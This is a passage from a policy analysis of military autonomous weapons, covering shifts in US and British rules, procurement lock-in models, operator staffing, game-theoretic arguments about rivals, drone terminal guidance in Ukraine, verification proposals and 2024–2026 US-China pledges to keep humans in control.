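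The June memorandum directs agencies to use contracts or other means to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, as far as the law allows, but may grant exceptions for up to a year where national security requires it. The exceptions suggest that the government sometimes needs a company it is in dispute with. Vinh Nguyen, the first chief responsible AI officer of the National Security Agency, makes a broader point in a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), writing that the United States "cannot easily walk away from" a technology that it did not design.

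A company can limit how its own product is used if it is willing to lose the customer, but it cannot limit what the armed forces do with other suppliers' products. The memorandum also tells agencies to buy from several suppliers, and the government needs only one that accepts its terms. A weapon maker has somewhat more control because it can leave a function out, as the Australian firm DefendTex has promised to do. A general-purpose model already has the ability, so only the contract or the company's technical controls can prevent its use.

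### Britain and the other large military powers

Britain's stated policy sounds stricter than the American one. Directive 3000.09 has never contained anything like the 2014 assurance to the House of Lords that a person authorises every release of a weapon. But the British defence ministry defined "autonomous" so narrowly that the term would not cover a Harpy, which would be autonomous under the American definition. A government using the British definition could renounce autonomous weapons without giving up anything it was likely to own.

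Changes in a ministerial promise are hard to track because it has no numbered clauses, but votes give a rough second measure. In their review of the 2023 directive, the Harvard Human Rights Clinic and Human Rights Watch named ten states that were investing heavily in autonomous weapons technology and had consistently resisted negotiating a treaty: the United States, Australia, Britain, China, India, Iran, Israel, Russia, South Korea and Turkey. When the UN committee voted in October 2026 on starting negotiations, only the United States, Russia and Israel voted against. This is weak evidence that the other seven changed their positions, since they may have abstained or stayed away, and the resolution left room for a non-binding text. Still, it is the opposite of what one would expect if every military power were steadily hardening its position against limits.

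### Which way the American rules have moved

Between 2012 and 2023, military rules on autonomy loosened in some places and tightened in others. The looser clauses mostly cover supervised defensive weapons, which already selected targets themselves, and allow the supervisor to be further away. The tighter clauses mostly cover weapons that need senior review, adding a geographic limit and a requirement to return for review when the weapon changes. An offensive weapon like the Harpy faced somewhat stricter rules after 2023 than before, though any one of four officials could now request a waiver.

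The official reasons for the rules have changed more steadily than the rules themselves. In 2012 the only stated aim was to reduce the chance and the consequences of failures that lead to unintended attacks. The 2017 changes were administrative. In 2023 the justification combined caution with speed. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defence, wrote that the update would help keep the department "on the cutting edge" of both new systems and safety, and another official called it "a clarification, not a major change", according to the department's published account. By 2026 the White House was complaining of "undue bureaucracy" and of competitors who cared little for human oversight. The 2026 memorandum puts speed first, with reliability and accountability as conditions on it.

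If the Pentagon's rewrite follows those reasons, the clauses most likely to change are the second review before fielding and the rule on modified weapons. The phrase about human judgement will probably survive, since it has outlasted every revision so far and is vague enough to fit almost any weapon. A later administration could restore a safeguard that had been removed. Changing the directive takes only a deputy secretary's signature, and the limit on American mines outside Korea went back and forth with each change of president. But by then, weapons that had never passed the safeguard would already be in service.

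## Does procurement make autonomy expensive to remove?

By the time a weapon is in service, its owner has also paid to train crews on it, write manuals for it and have a contractor maintain its software. If the force later decides it has given the machine too much autonomy, reversing that decision may cost more than choosing differently would have at the start.

### How the worse choice becomes the better buy

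In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist Brian Arthur studied technologies that become more valuable as more people adopt them, often because users gain experience and makers fix the faults. He called this increasing returns. In his model, each buyer replaces an old machine when it wears out, picks whichever new technology is worth more at that moment, and keeps it.

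Suppose a force can buy manual weapons, which a person controls, or autonomous ones. The first manual weapon is worth 10 and the first autonomous one 8. Each weapon the force fields adds 0.1 to the value of the next one of the same kind. With A autonomous and M manual weapons in the field, the next autonomous one is worth 8 + 0.1A and the next manual one 10 + 0.1M. The table assumes that the force has so far bought only autonomous weapons.

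| Autonomous units in the field | Value of another autonomous unit | Value of a manual unit | Cost of bringing manual control back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 30 | 11 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 18 | 10 | 324 |

After 20 autonomous units, autonomy and manual control are equally attractive. Beyond that, a new buyer prefers autonomy, although manual control began as the better choice. A force that had fielded 100 manual units instead would now value the next manual unit at 20. The force that bought autonomy has ended up with the weaker option, even though each purchase after the first 20 made sense at the time.

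The last column shows the total a government would have to pay buyers to choose manual control until it caught up with autonomy. With 30 autonomous units in the field, the first buyer needs 1 point, the second 0.9, and so on down to 0.1 for the tenth, for a total of 5.5. With 100 in the field, the first buyer needs 8 points and the government has to pay 80 buyers. The total grows roughly with the square of the number of units beyond 20, so reversing early is far cheaper than reversing late. A subsidy of 1 point per buyer would be enough at 30 units but would not persuade even the first buyer at 100. Arthur likewise found that small subsidies do not revive a technology that has fallen far behind.

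The example does not explain why anyone would buy the first 20 autonomous units. If all buyers were alike, they would all choose manual control from the start. A manufacturer or government could persuade early buyers to choose autonomy by making up the difference. This would take 21 points in total, far fewer than the 324 needed to undo the result later.

Chance can have the same effect if buyers differ. Suppose half of them have the preferences above, while the other half face an enemy who jams radio links and so value autonomy at 10 and manual control at 8. If they buy in random order, each purchase is equally likely to raise or lower autonomy's lead by one. Once either kind leads by more than 20, both groups buy that kind. This takes about 440 purchases on average, and the two kinds are equally likely to win.

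Arthur thought a different route was the most common in practice. Buyers adopt a technology because it suits their circumstances, and by the time those circumstances change, users and supporting equipment have adapted to it. Patriot's automatic mode fits this pattern fairly well. It suited defense against Scuds in 1991, but by 2003, when nearly everything flying over Iraq was friendly, the Army had built its habits around it.

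A technology can also become more useful as more connected users adopt it. *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.net, gives the example of railway track gauge, which is worth more to a company if more connecting lines use it. Drones that share a data link and control software are similar, so a unit that flew its drones by hand might lose contact with other units' drones.

However, the model fits a market better than an army. Arthur's buyers act separately, and none of them will accept a worse machine today so that others benefit later. A defence ministry buys for everyone, so it can choose the worse machine for the sake of later benefits. The example also depends on continued gains. If its autonomous weapons stopped improving after 15 units, they would reach 9.5 and never catch up. Nobody has measured the 0.1 for a real weapon, so the example shows how lock-in could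 arise but not that it has.

### Replacing the people

An automatic mode is usually a setting that a commander can forbid the same day. The main expense is replacing the people whose work the machine took over.

A force flying 100 drones needs 100 operators on every shift if each drone has its own pilot, but only 10 if one operator can supervise ten drones. To go back to one pilot per drone, the force would have to find and train 90 more people, or 270 if it flies around the clock in three shifts. Until they are ready, it could fly only 10 of its 100 drones at a time.

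| Drones per operator | Operators for 100 drones | Extra operators needed to return to one each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 20 | 80 |
| 10 | 10 | 90 |
| 20 | 5 | 95 |

In a fleet of 100 drones, half of the operator jobs go when each operator takes on a second drone, while doubling the load from ten to twenty removes only five more. A modest first expansion therefore accounts for most of the operators that a full reversal would have to restore. A partial reversal takes far fewer people. Going from ten drones per operator to five requires just ten more operators, and each drone gets twice as much attention.

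These calculations cover flying the drones, but a person can approve an attack without flying the drone. If each of an operator's ten drones finds one possible target an hour, and judging a target takes two minutes, approvals take up 20 minutes of the hour. The force could then require a human decision for every attack without hiring anyone. But if all ten drones find a target in the same minute, the last one waits 18 minutes for a decision, and the target may have gone. Restoring human approval is therefore easy for a patrol, but in a mass attack it would require more operators or risk losing targets. A mass attack is also when Aegis crews have the best reason to use their most automatic setting.

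Headcounts also understate the problem, because new operators take time to become skilled. Hawley thinks people learn to supervise an automated weapon by working through difficult cases over a long period. By his account, the Army before 2003 focused on certifying Patriot crews for the duty roster, and its own board of inquiry later criticised the resulting "rote drills". The drills left crews about as poor as the software at handling anything unusual. In 2017, fourteen years after the Air Force withdrew the batteries' right to fire, Hawley still thought the crews lacked the skill to use that right well.

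Automation was only part of the reason, since the Army could have changed its training and personnel rules without modifying the weapon. But an automatic mode makes it easy to let skill decline, because the weapon keeps working without it.

### What designers settle early

Autonomy is hard to remove partly because of how the Pentagon buys weapons. In what Hawley calls the "irreversible waterfall", officials write detailed requirements at the start, and the programme then moves through development, testing and deployment without returning to earlier stages. Testing comes so late that programme offices, which answer for schedules and budgets, rarely have the time or money to redesign anything. The timing is especially bad for human control because, as Hawley concedes, specialists like him give their best advice once a prototype exists, and by then few changes are possible.

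Commanders can order Patriot's automatic mode turned off, but giving operators more influence while it is on would mean changing the control logic. A force with such a system can easily choose between a great deal of automation and much less, but it has to pay for a redesign to get any level in between.

Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* makes a broader case that early software decisions raise the risk of accidents years later. Two older theories dominate this subject. One holds that complex, tightly connected systems will inevitably fail now and then, and the other that disciplined organisations can run them safely. Both start from the moment a force receives its equipment, whereas Ding starts from the contract. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps in which the concept stage accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of the decisions that affected safety. He then examines three accidents and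 one success:

- **Aegis.** In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the manufacturer, RCA, wanted the display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. He had served in the Vietnam War on ships with earlier systems of this kind. RCA left the feature out, and the crew of the Vincennes had to work out the change in altitude for themselves in the middle of a battle. Jaffe recalled that the Navy would discuss the software specification with RCA in a single meeting of a few hours.
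- **Patriot.** Hawley found in user tests that an insect landing on an early version of the controls could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money.
- **USS John S. McCain.** The Navy contracted in 2008 for a navigation system that replaced the ship's mechanical throttles with touch screens. In August 2017 the crew lost track of which station controlled which propeller, and the destroyer turned into the path of a tanker. Ten sailors died. When the Navy then asked its crews, they "overwhelmingly" preferred mechanical controls.
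- **Kessel Run.** The Air Force awarded Lockheed Martin a contract for new planning software in 2006, and a decade later the programme still had little contact with its users. The Air Force replaced it with Kessel Run, an in-house team that releases software in small steps and asks users what is wrong. During the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, the planning tool began to fail under the number of flights, and the team fixed it within 12 hours.

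Of these cases, the McCain is the closest to a rollback. In August 2019 the Navy announced that it would put physical throttles back. The announcement followed a fatal collision two years earlier and a survey, and the work on the ships had yet to be done. The case is a fair guide to what happens when a force removes the hardware a person would need to take over, although steering by touch screen is not autonomy.

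Ding shows convincingly that known faults survived because correcting them had become inconvenient. He shows less clearly how much the buying process matters compared with other factors. His four cases are all American. Three are disasters, and the fourth is an evacuation that lasted 17 days. He does not examine weapons that came out of the same slow process and worked safely. His aim is also to explain accidents, so the connection with lock-in is indirect. If it is hard to fix a display late in a programme, it is probably hard to give operators a larger role then too.

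Kessel Run's approach may make autonomy easier to remove, since a team that can repair software overnight could remove a targeting function just as fast. It could also add one just as fast, which makes the Pentagon's rule that a substantially changed weapon needs a new review more important.

### The American build-up

The United States is now creating conditions in which increasing returns could take hold. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defence, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. It reportedly missed that target, and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group took over the work. In December 2025 the Army announced that it would spend $1 billion on about 340,000 small drones over two years, a little under $3,000 each (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*).

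The larger changes came in the second half of 2026. On 1 July the Pentagon put all its uncrewed programmes under one portfolio manager, who reports directly to the deputy secretary. The manager's authority covers the separate services' funding lines and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, according to the official release (Seapower, *Department of War Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, 2026). On 30 September Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command and set up a team, Project Agincourt, to prepare it. He argued that technology was changing faster than the military could buy it (Oliverio, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, 2026).

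The table separates what the Pentagon has done from what it still needs, because an announcement is easy to mistake for a decision. Its sources are Vincent's *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), her later report of a Pentagon memo dated 30 November, and Oliverio's budget figures.

| Step | Position in early December 2026 | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Portfolio manager | Established in July | Nothing further from Congress to begin work |
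| Project Agincourt | At work, with two leaders appointed | Results by 1 October 2027 |
| New career fields for robotics | Announced; direction to the services due by 4 December | Each service has to create them |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | Mission approved; initial operations due by 1 October 2027 | A law, and a commander, whose name is due to reach the president by 7 January |
| $53.6 billion for 2027 | Requested | Approval by Congress |
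| About $50 billion in "one-time" money | Sought | A separate budget bill |

The Senate Armed Services Committee had already written a four-star command for robot warfare into its draft defence bill in June, before Hegseth's announcement, as Novelly (2026) reported in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*. If Congress does not pass a law in time, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the November memo, a copy of which Vincent obtained. The command could then start work on schedule, but a later secretary could take the authority back without asking Congress.

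The money is less certain. Hegseth wants to get the $50 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets some budget bills pass the Senate by a simple majority. *‘A terrible risk’* (Novelly, 2026) reported in June that senators who write the spending bills doubted there would be another such bill for defence. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reported that in October the bill's passage was still in doubt and the command's start-up money depended on it. The $50 billion and the $53.6 billion may also overlap, so adding them could count the same money twice.

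Not all of the $53.6 billion would buy autonomy. The request sets aside $16.9 billion for uncrewed systems, $14.4 billion for defences against drones, $13.5 billion for supplying forces under attack, $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy" and $4.3 billion for institutions and staff. Collaborative autonomy, the item explicitly about machines working together, is about 8 per cent of the total. A person can fly many of the drones in the uncrewed systems item, so the build-up commits the United States to uncrewed weapons much more firmly than to weapons that choose their own targets.

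Lock-in depends on whether funding is regular or one-time, as well as on the amount. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of its own bill, lists $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them. That includes an extra $3 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, to move more of this work into the regular budget. The bill is not law, and its total is far below the Pentagon's request, though the two may not count the same things. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that "one-time infusions of cash alone" will not produce lasting progress. Regular funding pays for offices and production lines whose staff expect to be there next year and will argue for their budgets. A smaller annual sum could therefore make autonomy harder to remove than one large purchase of drones that crews use up. However,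 Congress votes on the regular budget every year, so it has a routine chance to cut.

Plans can have effects before anyone pays for them. Arthur's later article, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), adds that buyers' expectations about what others will choose can strengthen lock-in. A company that believes in the new command may hire engineers for it now, and a young officer may choose a career in it. In June the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, gave them another reason to do so. If the reconciliation bill failed, he said, the department would have to ask how many "exquisite" weapons, meaning expensive and highly capable ones, it would sacrifice for cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg (2026), in *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). So far this is a threat made in a budget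 negotiation. Cutting the older weapons would contribute more to lock-in than buying the drones, because the crews and factories that offer an alternative would go too.

### Cancelled programmes and short-lived drones

Governments also cancel many weapons during procurement, including LOCAAS and other American, British and German loitering munitions that never reached service. The Pentagon gave up on the planning software that Kessel Run replaced after ten years of work on it. These cases count against any claim that spending alone makes a programme unstoppable.

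The cancelled programmes fit the model well, though, because a weapon that never reaches the troops has no trained crews and replaces no operators. In terms of the example, the Pentagon stopped before the 20th unit. The anti-ship Tomahawk did enter service, but the Navy never came to depend on it. A harder test of the model would be a widely used autonomous weapon whose owner has already given up the alternative, and no cancelled programme provides one.

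Small drones may lock in a military's choices less than ships do because they do not last as long. A navy that builds a destroyer around Aegis is committed to that system for decades. The Army plans to receive its 340,000 drones within two years and will destroy many of them in use, and it can buy a different kind when it replaces them.

How much that helps depends on where the gains come from. If they depend on the number of units in service now, a force that fields 100 autonomous drones and loses them all would value the next one at 8 again, and a new buyer would return to manual control at 10. If they depend on how many units buyers have ever adopted, as Arthur assumed, the next autonomous drone would still be worth 18. Gains from spare parts and trained crews depend mostly on units in service, while gains from software, combat data and commanders' trust depend mostly on past adoption.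 Even a drone that flies only once can therefore improve the next one's targeting program, so the advantage may remain after the airframe is lost.

Large numbers of drones do not by themselves make pilots impractical. Spread evenly over two years, 340,000 drones is about 470 a day. If a pilot can fly eight one-way missions a day, 60 pilots could use them all. A million drones a year would take about 340 pilots. Launches in a war are never spread so evenly, and every front-line unit needs its own pilots, so the actual number needed would be much higher. But the need for autonomy comes more from launching many drones at once, or from jamming, than from the size of the stockpile.

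The new career fields could make autonomy harder or easier to remove. They will create officers whose promotion depends on autonomous weapons, which is a familiar source of institutional resistance to change. They could also solve one of Patriot's worst problems. Adam Telle, the acting Army secretary, said in October that a warrant officer specialty in robotics would let people keep their skills and teach other soldiers, according to Oliverio. But the Army will have the instructors it would need to train the other 90 operators only if those specialists keep flying drones by hand as well as supervising them.

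## Do rivals' expectations prevent a return to human control?

A force that hands decisions back to people must pay to retrain crews and replace equipment, whatever its enemies do. It may also have to fight an opponent that still leaves those decisions to machines. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defence, described this worry in March 2016. He said the United States would delegate lethal authority to machines only against things faster than human reactions, such as cyber attacks, but might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are" and would then have to decide how to compete. Sauer (2016), in *Stopping 'Killer Robots'*, quotes the remark as a sign that American restraint might not last.

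Work's worry leads to a general argument that once each side expects the other to fight at machine speed, giving up autonomy unilaterally looks like a loss, even to a government that would like everyone to give it up.

### A game with two possible outcomes

Suppose two rival states each choose between restraint, where a person approves every attack, and automation, where machines pick targets and fire at their own speed. If both choose restraint, each gets a payoff of 3. If both automate, each gets 1, because neither gains an advantage and both run a higher risk of accidents. A state that chooses restraint while its rival automates gets 0. The outcome depends on T, the payoff to a state that automates alone.

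| | State B restrains | State B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **State A restrains** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets T |
| **State A automates** | A gets T, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If T is 4, State A does better by automating whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B doesn't automate, and 1 instead of 0 if B does. B faces the same choice, so both automate and get 1, although both would prefer 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't help, because a state certain of its rival's restraint would still gain by automating.

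If T is 2, the best reply to restraint is restraint, since 3 is more than 2, but the best reply to automation is still automation. A's choice then depends on p, the probability it assigns to B restraining. Restraint yields 3p on average and automation yields 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so A should restrain if p is above one half. For any T below 3, the threshold is 1/(4 − T). It is 67 per cent when T is 2.5 and 91 per cent when T is 2.9, so restraint requires much more trust when the reward for cheating rises slightly.

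Once both states have automated, a state that returns to human control alone lowers its payoff from 1 to 0, whether T is 2 or 4. They would have to return together, and that arrangement would last if T is 2 and each expects the other to keep to it, but not if T is 4.

The result depends heavily on the payoff of 0 for restraining alone. If that payoff were 1.5, a state could return to human control by itself and be better off than under mutual automation. Some forces have been in roughly that position. Ukrainian Patriot crews took back some firing decisions during the war because their judgement saved interceptors, and the RAF stopped relying on Brimstone's radar in Afghanistan, where the insurgents had no such weapons. A payoff of 0 is realistic when a delay of seconds can lose the fight, as it can for a ship under missile attack.

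Governments may also value the outcomes differently. Sauer (2021) reports in *Stepping back from the brink* that India sees autonomy as a chance to catch up with more advanced militaries, so it might not prefer mutual restraint to mutual automation. Horowitz (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that autocratic rulers who distrust their own soldiers have a reason other than speed to prefer machines. But Sauer also reports a Chinese term, "battlefield singularity", for a feared point at which war moves too fast for people to follow. This suggests that at least some Chinese strategists see mutual automation as a bad outcome.

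Nobody can measure T, but Sauer gives reasons to think it is high. A weapon without a radio link is harder to jam and to detect, one person can command many of them, and the delay between an operator's order and the weapon's response disappears. He contrasts autonomy with weapons that governments have managed to restrict. Blinding lasers were a niche capability, and armies had partial substitutes for landmines and cluster munitions.

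### A setting that inspectors cannot see

Cold War arms control relied on counts that inspectors could check. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for counting nuclear weapons, and a 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe set counting rules for military hardware such as tanks. Inspectors can't check autonomy by counting, because almost any weapon could have it and, as Sauer observes, nobody can tell from the outside how much a weapon depends on human input.

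Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, describe the extreme case, in which the difference between a remotely controlled weapon and an autonomous one is a checkbox on a screen. They expect no state to let foreigners inspect its weapons' software. Even if one did, it could change the setting back within minutes of the inspection.

In the game, suppose T is 4 and a state that cheats has a probability q of being caught before it gains anything, after which its rival automates too. The expected payoff from cheating is then 4(1 − q) + q, or 4 − 3q, which is less than 3 if q is above one third. Restraint that would otherwise fail can therefore last if inspection has a little more than a one in three chance of catching a cheat. For a software setting, however, that chance may be close to zero.

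The ease of switching also helps a state that keeps its weapons under human control. If it has left the automatic mode installed, it can turn the mode on as soon as an attack shows that its rival has cheated. Holding back alone is then less dangerous in a long war, where there is time to respond, than against a surprise attack that destroys the means of responding. But the rival may see the installed mode as preparation for cheating, which makes it harder to trust a promise not to use it.

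Altmann and Sauer propose checking what weapons did instead of what they can do. A treaty would require states to fit weapons with "glass boxes", secure recorders that store the sensor data and commands passing between a weapon and its operators. If a state suspected another of an illegal autonomous attack, it could ask for the records, and the accused state would give them in encrypted form to an international monitoring body. This suits weapons with several modes, because the records would show which mode the crew used.

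The proposal works better for a reusable aircraft than for a drone that blows itself up. The explosion would destroy the drone's recorder, so any surviving records would have to be kept by the operator. Those records would stop when the radio link failed, which is when the drone is most likely to be acting alone. The accused state would also hold the evidence until someone asked for it. Altmann and Sauer accept that verification would be difficult and suggest tamper-resistant databases.

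States might learn more from things that are slower to change than a setting. For example, a force that trains only one operator for every ten drones probably does not plan to have people approve each shot in a mass attack, though that ratio would not prove what happened in a particular strike.

### What jamming did in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the closest thing to a test of the argument, since both sides want every advantage and neither trusts the other. Many of the small attack drones there are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using video from the drone's camera. Jammers can cut the link between pilot and drone, and even without jamming it often fails near the end of the flight, when the drone drops low and hills or buildings block the signal.

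Both sides responded by adding terminal guidance. The pilot marks a target while the picture is still clear, and software steers the drone into it even if the link then fails. The pilot still picks the target, so this resembles the American Switchblade more than the Israeli Harpy. It expands autonomy mainly because the pilot can no longer call off the attack after losing the link.

Early figures suggest that such drones were a small minority. In a March 2025 study for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar counted about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones among the nearly two million that Ukraine acquired in 2024, or about 0.5 per cent. In 2025 the Pentagon gave the software company Auterion a contract of about $50 million to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits. Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million FPV drones that year, so the kits would have equipped 0.7 per cent of them. The true share was probably higher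 because other companies sold guidance too. Both armies change their drones within months, so the share in late 2026 could be very different.

Estimates of how much guidance helps come mostly from people with a stake in the answer:

| Source | Hit rate when flown by hand | Hit rate with guidance | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max Makarchuk, AI lead at Brave1, speaking to Reuters in October 2024 | 30–50%, and as low as 10% for new pilots | About 80%, as a prediction | Brave1 is the Ukrainian government body that promotes defence technology |
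| Bondar, March 2025 | 10–20% | 70–80% | She relied largely on Ukrainians who build, buy or use the drones |
| Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British think tank, February 2025 | 20–40% reach the target | No figure | They depend on access to Ukrainian units |

The estimates give similar hit rates for drones with guidance but different ones for drones without it. At the middle of each range, guidance doubles the hit rate in Makarchuk's estimate (from 40 to 80 per cent) and raises it fivefold in Bondar's (from 15 to 75 per cent). None of these figures comes from a controlled trial in which the same pilots attacked similar targets with and without guidance. Crews may also use guided drones on the targets that software follows best, such as a vehicle in the open, which would make guidance look more effective than it is.

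The gap between the two estimates affects how much an army would lose by giving up guidance. Auterion's contract comes to about $1,500 a kit, so if an ordinary drone costs $500, a guided one costs $2,000. By Makarchuk's numbers, a hit then costs $1,250 without guidance and $2,500 with it. By Bondar's, it costs about $3,300 without guidance and $2,700 with it. Cheaper modules would pay for themselves on either estimate, and commanders also care about pilots' time and safety. But if Makarchuk's smaller estimate of the benefit is right, a return to manual flying seems feasible in some places, especially where there is little jamming.

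Russia's V2U drone is the main reported exception to the rule that a person picks the target, and that report comes from Ukrainian military intelligence. The agency publishes the foreign components it finds in Russian weapons to support tighter sanctions, and a drone that selects its own targets strengthens its case. As with the Kargu-2, wreckage can show that the drone was able to choose a target, but not whether it did.

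This only partly supports the argument about rivals. In the game, a state automates because it fears an automated opponent. Ukrainian pilots, however, would want terminal guidance even if no Russian drone had it, because they need it to hit targets despite jamming. An army that gave up guidance unilaterally would lose attacks to jammers, which have no targeting autonomy. An agreement to remove the guidance would therefore also have to limit jamming, and neither side could easily accept that while the other's drones were killing its soldiers.

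The same pressure also produced a solution that kept people in control. In 2024 Russian units began flying drones that trail a thin optical fibre, and Ukraine followed. The fibre carries the pilot's commands and the video, so radio jammers cannot affect them. The pilot can watch the target until impact and can turn the drone away at the last moment. The cable adds weight, limits the range and can snag, so fibre has not replaced radio. But its use shows that competition can push armies towards better communications as well as autonomy.

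Rivals' expectations would matter more if the armies took the next step and let software choose targets. An army that did this could launch many more drones with the same number of pilots. Its opponent would then face larger attacks and have a reason to do the same. This situation is much closer to the game than terminal guidance is.

### Speed and the risk of escalation

Altmann and Sauer argue that competition over autonomy would make wars more likely to start or spread by accident, as well as being hard to reverse. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

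1. Autonomy is mostly software, which states can copy or steal, and the hardware is increasingly commercial. The price of the laser sensors used in self-driving cars had fallen from five figures to a few hundred dollars. If one leading state deploys autonomous weapons, others will find it easy to follow.
2. The advantage lies in speed, so each side reduces the human role to general oversight.
3. In a crisis, two swarms operate close together, and each must react to signs of attack in a fraction of a second. One might mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame and fire.
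4. The other responds. Neither side could have tested for this, because it could not rehearse with its opponent's software.

Altmann and Sauer support the last step with cases from commerce. In 2011 the pricing programs of two Amazon sellers reacted to each other and raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million. In May 2010 automated trading contributed to a sudden crash on the New York Stock Exchange, which safety mechanisms halted by suspending trading. Altmann and Sauer point out that an authority above the traders could impose such mechanisms, but states have no such authority above them. During the Cold War, officers who received false warnings of nuclear attack had time to check them, because a ballistic missile took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive.

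There is also some evidence from a wargame by RAND, an American research organisation. Sauer describes how players set their forces to "full auto" to show resolve, and in one case the systems used force when the humans had not meant to. A state could likewise automate to signal resolve, even if it did not need the speed. But a single episode in a game is weak evidence of how often this would happen.

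The market analogy also has limits. Trading programs make huge numbers of small transactions, and a firm loses money by sitting out. A navy facing another in a tense strait can program its machines to hold fire unless they are hit. This would add some risk of losing the first exchange, and the real disagreement is over whether commanders would accept that risk. Altmann and Sauer limit their claim to conflicts in which both sides have such weapons, so it does not apply to a war like the one in Afghanistan.

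Horowitz thinks AI could either strengthen or weaken stability. Against the pessimists, he mainly argues that militaries want their systems to work and leaders want to control escalation, so both have reasons to resist handing over important decisions. He also argues that faster detection could give leaders more time to think. He applies these points chiefly to nuclear weapons and is more worried about conventional ones. According to *Risky Business*, a summary of his views by NTI, a group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, he saw a potentially large risk to crisis stability from autonomy in conventional forces. He added that fighting at machine speed can lead to faster defeat as well as faster victory.

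A cautious commander may avoid a weapon that could lose the war in minutes. But Horowitz notes that a government afraid of losing that quickly might loosen its control of nuclear weapons, for example by letting local commanders launch them or by planning to fire on warning of an attack.

He also describes a way back to human control that does not require a rival's cooperation. In his model, users first trust a new technology too much, then too little, then about as much as it deserves. Accidents in the early period can produce "adoption backsliding", in which officials turn against the technology as a whole. His example is the collapse of funding for AI research after earlier disappointments. The Patriot accidents of 2003 are a closer case because they involved a weapon, and they led commanders to move firing authority upward but keep the automatic mode. Backsliding may therefore be more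 likely to change who authorizes firing than to reduce the weapon's autonomy.

Scharre's views fall between these two. Altmann and Sauer quote him as saying that victory in a battle between swarms may depend on having the best algorithms, which would make T high. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said the tempo of war could eventually exceed what people can manage, but that this might take several decades. If he is right about the timing, most forces can still make their weapons somewhat less autonomous today without losing a war because of it.

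Altmann, Sauer, Horowitz and Scharre all have professional commitments on the subject. Altmann and Sauer belong to a group that helped found the campaign to ban autonomous weapons, while Horowitz and Scharre both worked on the American policy that permits them after review. Horowitz says there is not yet enough evidence to make even a weak empirical claim about AI and nuclear stability. Evidence about battles between swarms is also largely lacking, since both sides would need to have swarms.

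### Promises about nuclear weapons

The decision to use nuclear weapons is the best counterexample to the argument about rivals. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France told other members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that humans would remain in control of that decision. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision. Horowitz takes the agreement as evidence that even these two rivals share an interest in avoiding an accidental war.

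Neither country can inspect the other's command system, so the promise has the same verification problem as a promise about drones. It is more believable because each side would probably keep it anyway. A government that trusts its submarines to survive a first strike gains little by letting a machine retaliate a few minutes sooner, and it would risk starting a nuclear war by mistake. In the game, a state does worse by automating alone than by showing restraint, and it loses almost nothing if it is the only one to show restraint.

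By this reasoning, restraint should be weaker where governments doubt that their weapons would survive an attack. Horowitz suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might be more tempted by automation. Russia is a mixed case. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that could, by most accounts, pass launch authority to local commanders if the general staff did not answer after an attack. In 2018 Vladimir Putin described an uncrewed underwater vehicle that would carry a nuclear warhead.

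The 2024 agreement does little to keep conventional weapons under human control, where seconds can matter and a mistake seems more tolerable. It also doesn't cover autonomous conventional weapons that could threaten nuclear forces, such as drones that track submarines. Altmann and Sauer worry that the possibility of attacks by such weapons would make nuclear rivals more nervous, even if nobody expected the attacks to succeed.

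### Shenzhen, November 2026

Washington and Beijing returned to the subject in September 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They met again in Shenzhen in November. On 20 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Lawder and Chiacu (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

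Bessent's words leave the scope of the agreement between Trump and Xi unclear. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that people should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, but also that it should not be autonomous "for major military actions". If the first phrase describes the agreement and covers older automatic weapons, it would rule out the way ships defend themselves against missiles. If the second does, a single drone or a ship's gun could probably still choose its own targets. The two countries have not explained how the agreement will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

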